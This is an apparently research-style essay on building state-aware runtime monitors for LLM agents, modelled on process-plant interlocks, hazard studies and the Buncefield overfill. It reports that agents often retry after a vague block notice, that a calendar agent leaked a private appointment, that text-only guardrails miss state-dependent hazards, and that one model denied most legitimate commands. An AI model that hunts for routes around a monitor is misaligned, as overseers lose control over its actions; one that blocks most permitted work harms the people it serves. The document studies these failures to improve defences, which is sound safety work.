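# State-aware runtime monitors for LLM agents, designed from industrial interlock practice

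## Interlocks in process plants and monitors for LLM agents

An LLM agent is a large language model with access to tools, such as a database client or a payment service, so its output can change things outside the conversation. A runtime monitor is a component outside the agent that allows, blocks or stops the agent's actions while it runs. Refineries, chemical plants and fuel depots have long had similar safeguards, called interlocks. An interlock is logic that prevents or stops an action when stated conditions on the system's state do not hold. A state-aware monitor likewise checks the current state of whatever it protects, as well as the wording of the agent's request.

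Process engineers have spent decades working out, partly from accidents, how such a safeguard should get its measurements and how far people should rely on it. Most of their basic terms can be explained with a single tank as an example.

### An interlock against overfilling

In December 2005 a storage tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in England and the vapour exploded. According to *Buncefield response*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the accident injured over 40 people and the fire destroyed most of the site. The Process Safety Leadership Group, a joint group of industry and regulators, then wrote guidance for similar depots, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*. It includes a worked example of a tank 20 m high that holds 10,000 m³ and fills at up to 1,200 m³ an hour. At the maximum rate the level rises 4 cm a minute.

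The interlock on such a tank has three parts. A level sensor near the top, separate from the gauge that staff use day to day, sends its reading to a logic solver, which compares it with a limit. When the level reaches 19.92 m, the logic solver signals a valve on the inlet pipe to close. This valve is the final element, the part that acts on the process, and it fails closed, which means it shuts if it loses power.

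PSLG allows two minutes between the sensor's signal and the end of the flow, which includes time for someone in the control room to close a second valve if the first one sticks. In two minutes at full rate, 40 m³ flows in and raises the level by 8 cm, so the limit is 19.92 m, 8 cm below the rim. Under the guidance, this margin is a bare minimum, since liquid also surges during filling and expands when it warms.

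Closing the valve is a trip, an automatic stop of something already running. A trip takes the system to a safe state, in which the hazard cannot develop. For the tank, the safe state is a shut inlet. Even this needs some thought, because a valve that slams shut can send a pressure surge back along the pipeline or into the hose from a ship. In other settings, stopping is itself dangerous. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of AI systems that act through physical hardware, gives the example of a robot that is balancing or carrying a load.

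PSLG rules out automatic reset, so once the valve has closed, a person has to reopen it, even if the level has dropped back. Engineers call this a latched trip. Not every stop latches. *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* (2025) describes the control system for a particle detector full of liquid argon. It has "full stops", which wait for a person's acknowledgement, and "temporary stops", which let the equipment restart by itself when the condition clears.

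The same system has "start interlocks", which keep a unit from starting. More generally, a condition that must be true before an action may start is called a permissive. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) gives an example with a mixing tank. Its rules allow the command "Open inlet valve for filling" when the tank is at 50% and deny it at 96%. The command is the same in both cases, so any monitor that judges only the text, and always gives the same text the same answer, must get one of them wrong.

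A demand is an occasion when the protection is needed, such as when the level reaches 19.92 m. The interlock has missed the hazard if the valve stays open on a demand, while a spurious trip is when the valve closes though nothing was wrong. A spurious trip is obvious at once, but a high-level switch can sit idle for years and break without anyone noticing, which is why PSLG wants the whole chain tested at intervals. Operators should log both demands and spurious trips, but the guidance does not count a spurious trip as a failure to deliver the safety function. Treating spurious trips as less serious makes sense at a fuel depot, where they mostly mean a late delivery, but is less obviously right for a monitor that checks every write an agent makes.

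### Control system, alarm and safety system

The trip is the last of three safeguards on the tank. The first is the basic process control system, the instruments and controllers that run the plant and stop the transfer at the normal fill level. If they fail to stop it, an alarm sounds at 19.72 m, five minutes of filling before the level reaches the trip. An operator then has to notice the alarm, diagnose the problem, decide what to do and do it. PSLG counts the alarm as a safeguard only when this whole loop exists, including the operator, and warns against using it as the routine signal to stop filling. The alarm is meant to make demands on the trip rare.

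The trip's sensor, logic solver and valve belong to the safety instrumented system (SIS). A plant's SIS usually contains many such loops, each for one hazard, and engineers keep it separate from the basic control system. HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023) describes a petrol vapour recovery unit at a fuel terminal where the overfill protection ran through the basic control system instead. When that system failed, it held the inlet and outlet valves open, and liquid flowed through the unit and out of the air stack. The emergency shutdown depended on the same system. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards.

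Two international standards, both published well before LLM agents existed, cover this work. IEC 61508 applies to electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry. It deals with functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. IEC 61511 applies the same approach to the process industry, excluding nuclear plants, and covers a safety instrumented system (SIS) from concept through design, operation and maintenance to decommissioning. Both standards grade the reliability of a safety function using four safety integrity levels (SILs).

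### The agent loop and the place of the monitor

*PLCBench* (2026), which tests whether agents with access to industrial controllers can cause lasting physical effects, describes the control loops of a plant controller and an LLM agent side by side. A programmable logic controller (PLC), the computer that runs a machine or a section of plant, reads its sensors, evaluates its program and sends commands to valves and motors. The process responds, and the PLC reads the new sensor values on its next scan. In an agent's loop, the model selects one action, usually a tool call. A runner, ordinary software around the model, validates the call, executes it and returns an observation, which the model uses to choose its next action.

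The monitor checks the model's chosen action before it takes effect. *Agents as Software* (2026) illustrates this with a customer-service agent that looks up an order, checks the return policy and then tries to issue a refund of 127. All three tools are legitimate, but the monitor has recorded established facts during the run, including that the customer has not yet shipped the goods back. The refund requires a return status of "received", so the monitor blocks the call.

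The source of a monitor's facts matters as much as the location of its check. In the incident-response example of *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), the model can propose an operation and attach a note, but the note never reaches the monitor's temporal rules. Separate application functions validate approvals and classify content, so the model cannot make a dangerous step acceptable by describing it as approved.

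In this analogy, the agent corresponds most closely to the plant operator. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) describes an agent that controls instruments as a fallible operator that must not serve as the safety controller. The instructions in its prompt resemble an operator's written procedures. They help, but the model can misread them, so they are not enforceable limits.

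The parts of the interlock then correspond as follows.

| Part | On the tank | In an agent monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | High-level sensor, separate from the everyday gauge | The monitor's own reading of databases, permission services or job status, which it validates without relying on the agent's account (trusted state) |
| Logic solver | Device that compares the level with 19.92 m | Code that applies a rule to the trusted state and the proposed action |
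| Final element | Fail-closed valve on the inlet pipe | The point that lets an effect through or holds it back: a tool gateway, a conditional database write or a revocable credential |

The last row is the easiest to get wrong. Liquid enters the tank through a pipe that an engineer can find and fit with a valve, but an agent that can write and run scripts may have several ways to reach the same database. A gateway on one route doesn't block the others. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* therefore recommends that an agent's scripts call the same access-controlled interface as its ordinary tools, with no direct connections to the equipment.

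### A running example: the data platform

An agent might manage a company's data platform, which stores the files and tables that reports and automated jobs use. It may delete artifacts (stored files), promote snapshots (make one saved copy of a dataset the official version) and grant roles (give a person or program access rights). These three actions come from *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, in which Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) built sixteen such operations in a simulator and on PostgreSQL, a widely used database, and wrote down the conditions under which each action is safe.

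| Action | Conditions specific to the action | A hazard outside those conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Delete an artifact | Its record shows no references, and it still exists | A new reference has appeared in a separate table |
| Promote a snapshot | It has passed validation and is not yet the official version | Someone has already promoted a newer snapshot |
| Grant a role | An approval exists, the requester has authority, and the recipient lacks the role | The approval has expired |

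Every action also has three permissives: policy must allow it, the integrity check must pass, and the effect must not already be in place. The last column lists hazards that Zheng and colleagues deliberately left out of the rules to see what would happen.

The terms used for the tank apply to agents with little change. A demand arises when the agent proposes to delete an artifact that a job still uses. If the monitor allows the deletion, it has missed a hazard. If it blocks the deletion of an artifact that nothing uses, that is a spurious block. Timing also matters, because the agent may read that an artifact has no references, spend a minute planning, and request the deletion after a new job has started to depend on the artifact. The safe state is simple when the monitor blocks one action, since nothing changes, but it is much harder to define when the monitor stops a whole run halfway through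 a migration.

### How far the two fields have met

Most work linking interlocks and LLM agents so far has come from process control, where researchers have begun to place LLMs above existing plant controllers. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulates a reactor and distillation column with eight control loops, 22 alarms and eleven latched interlocks. One interlock stops the feed when the reactor holds too much liquid, much like the trip on the fuel tank. The LLM agents can change permitted setpoints and start standby pumps, but they cannot alter a trip limit or bypass an interlock. Without an agent, 18 of 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop. With an agent and a check on its proposals, the number fell to between five and eight for three of the four models.

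Those results are good, but the test conditions were favorable. The simulated clock pauses while the model runs, and the interlocks read the simulation's true state, so sensor faults never affect them. Vyas and Mercangöz also set the trip limits themselves, without the formal hazard study and SIL assessment that a real plant would need.

In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) put reasoning models in charge of a simulated Tennessee Eastman plant, a standard test problem in process control. The models could move setpoints within bounds, switch on ready-made control loops and start approved procedures. Only 3 of 156 runs ended in a trip, but conventional advanced control with no LLM had no trips. The models also intervened in 40 of the 60 runs where they should have left the plant alone. Rare interlock trips are therefore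 weak evidence that an agent is behaving well.

A few groups have moved from simulation to real equipment. The agent in *Narrow and Deep* (2026) can adjust a commercial air-drying plant, but only through a single write path. Fixed code checks whether the setting is on the permitted list, whether the value is in range, whether a person has recently intervened, and whether the change respects limits on size and frequency. It then writes the value and reads it back. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), an LLM runs a machine that deposits thin films, and the interlocks that restrict the operator's panel also restrict the agent. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet deliberately tried to break that safety layer.

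Fewer ideas have moved in the other direction, from process plants to LLM agents, and software developers have tended to adopt them one at a time. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent with deliberately independent layers of protection, so that a bug in one should not weaken another. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), on the stop controls in agent frameworks, cites IEC 61508. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper, proposes a stack of assurance layers for LLM agents with a final barrier that enforces limits during execution. AgentSpec, a language for writing runtime rules, already has a structure much like an interlock's. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) describes each AgentSpec rule as having a trigger, conditions and an enforcement action. That structure is easy to borrow, but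 most of the plant engineer's work is showing that the list of hazards is adequate and that the safeguard will act when it has to.

### Two differences from a plant

Much of the safety analysis for a tank follows from physics. The level can rise only if liquid comes in or expands, and the pipe and pump limit how fast. The earlier conversion of two minutes into 8 cm relied on those limits. No comparable law governs a data platform. Its hazards depend on rules and relationships that people add and change, and a deletion takes effect at once, without a gradual change to give warning.

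Zheng and colleagues tested a guard that checked the stated conditions in the same database operation that applied the effect. It let through no unsafe writes in 3,520 scripted decisions on the hazards it covered. But five hazards outside its rules, including the three in the table, got past it in every trial. This shows that a perfect score on the listed hazards is no evidence of protection against unlisted ones. It doesn't show how often real rules have such gaps, because the researchers chose the five hazards to fall outside the rules.

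The other difference is that an agent, unlike petrol flowing into a tank, can react to being blocked by looking for another way. Zheng and colleagues gave four small open models different notices after a block, in cases where no retry was safe. When the notice said only that the record's version had changed, and included a possibly outdated copy of the data, the models tried again 48.2% of the time. When it named the failed condition and gave the current value, they tried again 1.6% of the time. The guard stayed in force throughout, so these percentages measure attempts rather than accidents.

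People in plants also respond to safeguards, and PSLG warns that someone who knows a colleague will check their work may take less care over it. Analysts following the guidance can still use the task alone to estimate how often human error will start an overflow. For example, a weekly job with a 1% chance of a particular mistake gives 0.52 such events a year. An agent has no such fixed figure, because the number of unsafe attempts it makes depends partly on the feedback it gets from the monitor.

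## From a list of hazards to the state each check needs

Before anyone could set the 19.92 m limit on the fuel tank, someone had to recognise overfilling as a hazard and decide to detect it by measuring the liquid level. Plants do this with a hazard study, in which a team searches the design for ways it could go wrong. Engineers then turn the findings into a table of what each interlock must measure and do.

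### Two ways to search for hazards

The older method is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which began in process plants that handle fluids. According to IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), the international guide to the method, a team of specialists divides the system into parts and writes down each part's design intent: what it should do and within what range. The team then combines each property of the part, such as level or flow, with a set of guide words. The basic guide words are NO, MORE, LESS, AS WELL AS, PART OF, REVERSE and OTHER THAN, while EARLY, LATE, BEFORE and AFTER cover timing and sequence. The team skips combinations that make no sense. Each of the others suggests a possible deviation, and the team looks for its causes and consequences.

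Applying MORE to the fuel tank's level gives overfilling, which could be caused by a stuck gauge or an operator who sends the fuel to the wrong tank. The guide words also work on procedures and software. Applying BEFORE to the data platform's deletion step gives a deletion that runs before the backup.

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from commands instead of deviations. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides it into four steps. Analysts name the losses and hazards they want to prevent, draw the control structure (who commands what, and what feedback comes back), identify unsafe control actions, and work out how each one could come about. As Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in the *STPA Handbook*, a control action can be unsafe in four ways:

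- The controller does not give a command that safety requires.
- It gives a command that creates a hazard.
- It gives a command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops a continuing command too soon or keeps it up too long.

The handbook requires every unsafe control action to include its context, because almost no command is unsafe in every context, and engineers would leave out one that was. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, shows how to work through the contexts, using the automatic doors of a train. Whether it is safe to open them depends on whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency, and whether the train is lined up with a platform. Each of these three variables has two values, so there are eight contexts. Opening the doors is hazardous whenever the train is moving.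 If the train has stopped away from a platform, opening them is normally hazardous but is the right thing to do in an emergency. A second table covers the contexts in which leaving the doors shut is hazardous.

The columns of such a table also list the information the controller needs. Thomas concludes that nobody can design a controller to give safe commands if it lacks the values that the hazards depend on. For example, better programming won't help a door controller that has no information about whether the train is moving.

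### Hazard studies of AI agents

Recent work on agents has favoured STPA. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that it can identify causes of accidents that an unstructured analysis may miss. The closest application to a tool-using agent is *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026). Its example is a calendar agent with tools to list events, change an event and send an email. A user books a treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues, even though nobody has attacked it and each tool works correctly.

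The analysis starts with the people affected and what each values. The user values privacy and the other attendees value prompt notice, so a leak of private information and a late update both count as losses. Doshi and colleagues then ask which behaviours could lead to each loss and write a requirement to prevent it. They turn these requirements into rules that software can check. One rule is that an email must leave out any data that should be kept private from its recipient, and another is that an email to every attendee must directly follow each change to an event.

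The second rule is a problem for any monitor that can only block. A missing email is an omission, the first type on the STPA list, and blocking actions cannot get the email sent. Doshi and colleagues therefore include a "mustlist" of steps that have to happen, alongside lists of forbidden steps, permitted steps and steps that need a user's confirmation. Similarly, if a contractor leaves and nobody revokes their role on the data platform, a permissive on role grants will not revoke it.

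Doshi and colleagues tested their rules on a formal model with a tool that searches every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The tool quickly found leaks without the rules and found none with them. The researchers had not yet built the component that would intercept real tool calls. The privacy rule also depends on someone correctly labelling private data.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) takes the process through to running code. It applies STPA to an LLM-based tool that performs hazard analysis, and treats the model, the software checks around it and the on-call engineer as controllers. One hazard is that the tool emails a report while validation errors are still open. The analysis links each loss to a hazard, an unsafe action, a constraint and a specific enforcement point in the code, so anyone who later wants to remove a check can see why it exists.

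STPA doesn't produce a unique list, however. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied it to a coding agent inside a generic AI company, reconstructed from public documents. One unsafe action they found was a stop command from the oversight team that arrived after the agent had done damage. They acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly find different hazards in the same sources. They also used an LLM to suggest how the unsafe actions could arise, and warn that this can skew which scenarios get considered. STPA lets reviewers see and challenge the analysts' choices, but it can't show that the list is complete.

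### The cause-and-effect matrix

A hazard study produces long worksheets, and the programmer of a safety system needs something shorter. IEC's *Cause and effect matrix* (2018) standardises the usual format. The matrix lists causes (signals from sensors or other sources) and effects (actions such as closing a valve or sounding an alarm), with a mark wherever a cause triggers an effect. For the fuel tank, marks would link the 19.92 m signal to "close inlet valve" and the 19.72 m signal to "sound alarm". The standard exists partly because process engineers and operators often find full logic diagrams too complex. With a matrix, someone who knows the plant can check the interlocks without reading the program.

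The same benefit applies to agents, where the person who knows which jobs use an artifact may never read the monitor's code. Four rows for the data platform could look like this, with the hazard added and the conditions written as permissives.

| Hazard | State the monitor needs | Allow only if | Otherwise | Kind of state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes an artifact that a job still uses | Current references, from every table that can hold one | There are none | Block, and return the references found | Environment |
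| The agent deletes an artifact that nobody can restore | Time of the last completed backup and of the last change | The backup is newer than the change | Block until a backup finishes | History |
| The agent replaces the official snapshot with an older one | Validation result, and version numbers of both snapshots | The new one has passed and has the higher number | Block, and return the official version number | Environment |
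| The agent grants a role without a valid approval | Approval record, with requester, recipient, role and expiry time | It covers this exact grant and has not expired | Block, and ask the approver | Authority |

The first row began as an unsafe control action in the handbook's form: the agent (source) provides (type) a delete command (action) while a job still refers to the artifact (context), which leads to the loss of data the job needs (hazard). The second column comes from the context. Its words "every table that can hold one" matter because a reference in a separate table was one of the hazards that the guard built by Zheng and colleagues missed.

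The first two rows concern the same action, so they combine. A deletion is safe only when there are no references and a recent backup exists, which is one of the four possible combinations. When every condition must hold, a designer can join them with "and". A full table of contexts becomes more useful when conditions conflict, as they do for a stopped train in an emergency. On the software platform, an engineer might urgently need a role during an outage when the approval expired an hour ago. It is better to decide that case in advance than to leave it to whoever is on call.

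### Environment, authority and history

The last column of the matrix matters because the monitor gets each kind of state from a different source, and each kind can be wrong in a different way.

Environment state is the current condition of whatever the agent's action would change. The monitor can usually read it directly from the database or the job scheduler. The main difficulty is that other people and programs keep changing it.

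Authority state covers who may do what, and with whose approval. A monitor can't determine it by inspecting the artifact or the role. It is also the easiest kind of state to fake in text, since anyone can write that the manager has agreed. A classifier can detect that claim, but only the approval record shows whether it is true. The handbook's kinds of context include environmental conditions, the state of the process and previous actions, but authority has no separate entry, so a team that copies the list could overlook it.

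History state is what happened earlier, and in what order. If the present state doesn't show this, the monitor must have recorded it at the time. IEC warns that cause-and-effect matrices typically aren't designed for sequences. For a simple case like the backup, the designer can work around this by storing the history as two timestamps and comparing them like any other state. Longer sequences need a temporal monitor, which checks rules about the order of events.

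There is some evidence that checks that use a session's history catch attacks that checks on single actions would miss. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) replayed recorded agent runs from two existing benchmarks against several approval policies. One policy required a person to approve every write. Another also tracked the session and required approval for any call that could send data out after the agent had read something. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. The write policy would have paused that action in 18 of these runs, and the session policy in all 29. In 1,209 harmless runs, the session policy added only nine approval requests to the write policy's 1,895. But when Waghmare and Sufi treated web visits as ordinary reads rather than as a possible way to send data out, the session policy also caught only 18 attacks.

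### The answerability audit

A matrix lists the state each check needs, but the monitor may not receive it. Taukoor and colleagues propose an "answerability audit" to find out whether it does. The auditor writes down the information the right answer depends on and the information the monitor gets, then pairs one command with two states that require opposite answers. If the monitor's input is identical in both cases, the monitor cannot reliably get both right.

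As the mixing tank showed, a monitor that always returns the same answer for the same text must be wrong in one of the two states. Answering at random does no better on average. Suppose the correct answer is "allow" in the first state and "deny" in the second, and the monitor returns "allow" with probability q. It is right with probability q in the first state and 1 − q in the second, so the expected number of correct answers is q + (1 − q) = 1 for any q. If the two answers are independent, the probability that both are right is q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4.

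The proof doesn't depend on the model, so a larger or better-trained one has the same limit. Adding the rules doesn't help either, because a monitor can't apply a rule against filling above a certain level if it has no reading of the current level.

#### The experiment

Taukoor and colleagues built 50 test cases from 35 different commands. The cases came from a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door, and each consisted of a command and a machine state. The command was unsafe in 33 cases and safe in 17. Thirty of the cases formed 15 pairs, and in 12 of those pairs only one variable changed. In one pair the command was "Set machine speed to 100 RPM", and the only difference was whether something had interrupted the light curtain, a beam that detects a person reaching into the machine. Both starting states in each of the 12 one-variable pairs obeyed all the rules, so the danger came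 from carrying out the command.

Four small open models judged each case in three conditions. The prompt contained only the command in the first condition, the command and the equipment's rules in the second, and the command, rules and current state in the third. Each model answered five times per case, and its most frequent answer counted. A tie, or a reply that was neither "allow" nor "deny", counted as wrong. A pair counted as correct only if both answers were correct.

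| Model | Cases correct, text only (of 50) | Pairs, text only (of 15) | Pairs with rules | Pairs with rules and state | Cases correct with rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 33 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 48 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 18 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 43 |
| Mistral 7B | 17 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| Always deny | 33 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 |

Without state, the models solved a total of three pairs across both conditions. All three were luck, because the prompts within a pair were identical and the models gave inconsistent answers to repeated prompts. With state, three of the four models improved. In every pair that a model still failed, it gave the same answer to both cases. Those models had the information but didn't act on it, which needs a different fix from missing information.

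When given rules without state, Qwen gave no clear verdict in 37 of the 50 cases and Llama in 15. Some of their replies mentioned that machine values were missing, but the requested format had no option to defer. The missing verdicts may also reflect formatting failures or disagreement between repeats, so they do not show that the models could identify when to abstain. An agent monitor should still have an option to defer, backed by a fixed check of the state.

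#### Why raw accuracy misled

On text alone, Mistral Small denied every command and Mistral 7B allowed every one. Because the test set had 33 unsafe cases and 17 safe ones, Mistral Small got 33 right and Mistral 7B got 17, a gap of 32 percentage points. Anyone choosing a monitor by accuracy would pick Mistral Small, the larger model, but with the proportions reversed, Mistral 7B would have scored higher by the same margin.

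Both models score 50% on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsafe cases denied and the share of safe cases allowed. Both have a paired score of zero. Llama's result with state is perhaps more worrying because the rise in its total, from 29 to 34, looks like progress. A total of 34 is only one more than constant denial would get, and Llama still denied 94% of the cases and solved no pairs. An agent monitor with that record would look reasonable on a dashboard while blocking most legitimate work.

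#### The state swap and the text-only guardrails

Taukoor and colleagues tested whether the models were responding to the state values or became more accurate just because the prompt contained a block of numbers. They swapped the two states within each pair, which reversed the correct answers. Mistral Small, Qwen, Mistral 7B and Llama then got both answers right in 14, 11, 4 and 1 pairs, close to their original 13, 11, 4 and 0. The models were therefore responding to the values, but the swap can't show whether they reasoned about the rules or matched patterns.

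Taukoor and colleagues also tested Llama-Guard 3 and Granite Guardian 3, two content guardrails (models that flag harmful text). Neither received rules or state.

| Type of command | Flagged by Llama-Guard 3 | Flagged by Granite Guardian 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety depends on machine state | 0 of 28 | 12 of 28 |
| Value outside the permitted range | 4 of 35 | 27 of 35 |
| Asks to bypass a protection | 53 of 87 | 85 of 87 |
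| Claims an approval without evidence | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Labelled harmless | 2 of 49 | 26 of 49 |

Granite caught nearly all the requests to bypass a protection, which a text filter can reasonably be expected to recognize from their wording. It flagged 43% of the commands whose safety depends on state, but also 53% of the harmless ones, so its flags didn't help identify which commands needed an interlock. Llama-Guard flagged few harmless commands but missed all 28 commands whose safety depends on state.

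Checking an out-of-range command requires the rules but not live state, because the number is in the command's text. Mistral 7B denied 8 of the 35 out-of-range commands without the rules and 32 with them. A designer can apply the same distinction to a data platform, where a monitor needs live state to check references but not to enforce a fixed cap on how many files one command may delete.

#### Limits of the test

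Taukoor and colleagues wrote the commands, chose the states and made up all the rules except the filling station's, which came from a real controller. Fifteen pairs are enough to diagnose a missing input but are weak evidence of how often monitors lack one or how reliable any model is. The state they supplied was complete, correct, current and clearly named, which is the best case for a monitor. They did not send the commands to a real or simulated machine.

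A plain program that applied the rules to the state decided all 50 cases and all 15 pairs correctly. The same rules had supplied the correct answers, so the perfect score shows only that the inputs were sufficient to decide each case under those rules. It is not a strong argument for fixed logic, because a wrong or missing rule would make the program and the answer key wrong in the same way.

The impossibility result depends much less on the choice of model than the scores do. Models stronger than these four may well make better use of state, but none can recover a value that is missing from its input. The audit is also easy to reuse, since each row of a matrix already contains what a tester needs to write a pair of test cases. For the first row of the data platform, the tester submits the same deletion request to the monitor twice, once when the artifact has no references and once when it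 has one. If the monitor gives the same answer both times, it has failed, and the tester can then check whether it ever received the reference count.

### Can anyone list the hazards of an open-ended agent?

All of this requires a list of hazards to start from. HAZOP needs a complete and accurate description of the design, and Carlucci and colleagues decided against using it for their coding agent because it assumes well-defined parts with a clear intent. *ARGOS* (2026), a paper on robots that follow spoken or written instructions, argues that listing functions and looking up their risks fails when users can ask for anything, because each new instruction creates its own situation. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes that checks on an agent's actions need precise rules written by hand, and that this work grows as agents become more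 open-ended.

Nobody can list everything a user might ask a general assistant to do, but an agent acts through tools, and if the set of tools is finite, someone can go through it and mark the actions that can't be undone. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes classifying every call by whether it is reversible. A database change is reversible if the system can roll it back, while sending an email or deleting a file from a remote store that the system doesn't control is irreversible.

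Waghmare and Sufi did this for 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

| Class | Meaning | Tools | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | 333 | Show pending changes to code |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | 31 | Commit a change to a code repository |
| R2 | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known cost | 18 | Create a database table |
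| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | 39 | Reset the changes selected for a commit |
| R4 | Nobody can reverse or make up for the effect | 115 | Run a write query on a database |

So a list is feasible, and it cuts the work considerably, since 333 of the tools need no reversibility check. The labels are drafts. One of the two authors reviewed 148 of them with AI suggestions and agreed with the original label in only 75 cases. In 67 of the other 73, the new label was more cautious.

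Reversibility also depends on state, which is the larger difficulty. After an agent edited a test file, restoring a saved copy brought back the original every time if nobody had touched the file since, but erased a colleague's work every time if the colleague had edited it in the meantime. Backups can move an action to a safer class, which is why *Parallax* (2026) proposes taking a snapshot before every destructive action. But the matrix then needs two more conditions, that the snapshot exists before the action starts and that the restore checks for later changes.

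Waghmare and Sufi treat any call to a tool that isn't on the list as irreversible. This cautious default lets the monitor handle situations nobody foresaw, but people have to approve more calls. In their replay, the session policy required approval before anything in classes R2 to R4. Of 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without interrupting someone. The figure comes from a single model on benchmark tasks and may be quite different elsewhere, but people who have to approve requests that often may stop reading them.

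The reply is weakest for agents that can run arbitrary code. A command shell is a single entry on the list of tools but can do almost anything, so it has to be labelled R4 and every call needs approval, unless a lower layer, such as the database's own permissions, limits what the code can reach. Reversible actions can also do harm. An administrator can revoke a wrongly granted role in seconds, but whoever held it may already have read the data. Doshi and colleagues avoid much of the problem by giving each agent one narrow task, for which a team can write a fairly complete list of hazards. This loses some of what makes agents attractive, but that seems reasonable for an agent that can delete a company's data.

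## Where the monitor gets its state and how it knows the value is good

Taukoor and colleagues gave their models state that was complete, correct and current. A working monitor has to fetch its own values, and some of them will be missing or wrong. An error message is the easy case because it shows that the value is missing. *LLM-Guided Measurement Credibility Correction for Trustworthy Industrial Process Inference* (Zong, Jia and He, 2026) describes the harder case, in which a measurement is biased, delayed or stale but still looks plausible. The tank that overflowed at Buncefield had such a reading.

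### The two level instruments at Buncefield

The Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011) is the official account of what caused the explosion, written by the two British regulators that investigated it. The tank had two level instruments. A gauge displayed the level in the control room and fed three alarms. An independent switch, set above the alarm levels, should have closed the inlet valves and sounded a final alarm.

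At 03:05 the gauge stuck, and the displayed level stopped rising while petrol kept flowing in. All three alarms took their level from that gauge, so none sounded. The supervisors relied on the alarms to control filling, and by 05:37 petrol was spilling from the vents in the roof. The pipeline delivered 550 m³ an hour until a late increase to 900. Even at the lower rate, about 1,400 m³, nearly a quarter of the tank's capacity, would have flowed in during those two and a half hours.

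The switch failed for a different reason. It had a test lever, which a padlock had to hold horizontal in normal use because a dropped lever disabled the switch. The installers apparently took the padlock for an anti-tamper device and left it off, so a technician could test the switch successfully and then leave it disabled.

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again, which didn't fix the underlying fault. They didn't enter these faults in the defects log, and the operations manager didn't know how often the gauge stuck.

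The Competent Authority compares Buncefield with the March 2005 explosion at the Texas City refinery. The Baker report on that explosion concluded that protection should not rely on operators responding to alarms, and that overfill protection should be independent of normal monitoring. The Buncefield tank nominally met the second recommendation because it had a separate switch, but a separate sensor is of little use unless someone can tell whether it still works.

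### How plants check a reading

A safety function normally gets its own transmitter, the device that measures a quantity and sends the value on. The simulated reactor built by Vyas and Mercangöz shows why. Its normal pressure is 3.0 bar, and an interlock cuts the heating and opens the vents at 4.0 bar. In one fault, the controller's pressure reading falls 1.2 bar below the true value. The controller then lets pressure build until its reading returns to 3.0 bar, which would take the true pressure to 4.2 bar. An interlock with its own correct measurement acts at 4.0 bar. If it shared the faulty reading, it would receive a reading of only 2.8 bar at that point and would not act until the true pressure reached 5.2 bar.

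Engineers also test the reading itself. A range check rejects a level of 25 m in a tank 20 m high. A rate-of-change check rejects a level that rises faster than the tank can fill. In the PSLG example, the level rises by at most 4 cm a minute, so a jump of half a metre in one minute must be a fault. Digital instruments can also flag each value as, for example, "good", "bad" or "uncertain", which lets the safety logic distinguish a live measurement from an old one the system is still holding.

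Many transmitters send their reading as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps, with 4 for the bottom of the range and 20 for the top. A level transmitter on an empty tank therefore still sends 4 milliamps, and a current of zero can only mean a fault, such as a cut wire. Engineers call the 4-milliamp minimum a live zero. Many transmitters also deliberately send a current outside the normal band when they detect an internal fault.

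A stuck gauge can pass all of these tests, because its value is in range and never jumps. To catch it, the monitor has to compare the value with other data. The Competent Authority notes that later versions of the Buncefield gauging system could raise an alarm when the level and the filling data disagreed. Even with a later version, someone would have had to supply the filling data, because the control room had no flow reading for that pipeline.

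Comparing signals can reveal a fault quickly. Vyas and Mercangöz use a statistical monitor that learns how 42 signals normally move together. In a test with the biased pressure sensor, it confirmed a fault within a minute, mainly because the reading no longer fitted the others. That bias was large and sudden, so a slow drift would presumably take longer to detect. A mismatch also doesn't show which reading is wrong. The diagnosis step sometimes confused a biased pressure sensor with a restricted vent because the early symptoms are similar.

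Designers also decide in advance what happens when a value is bad. The safety logic can trip as if the level had crossed the limit, or it can raise an alarm and run on the remaining sensors for a limited repair time. At Buncefield the response was informal, and people nudged the instrument until it read again.

### The same checks on a data platform

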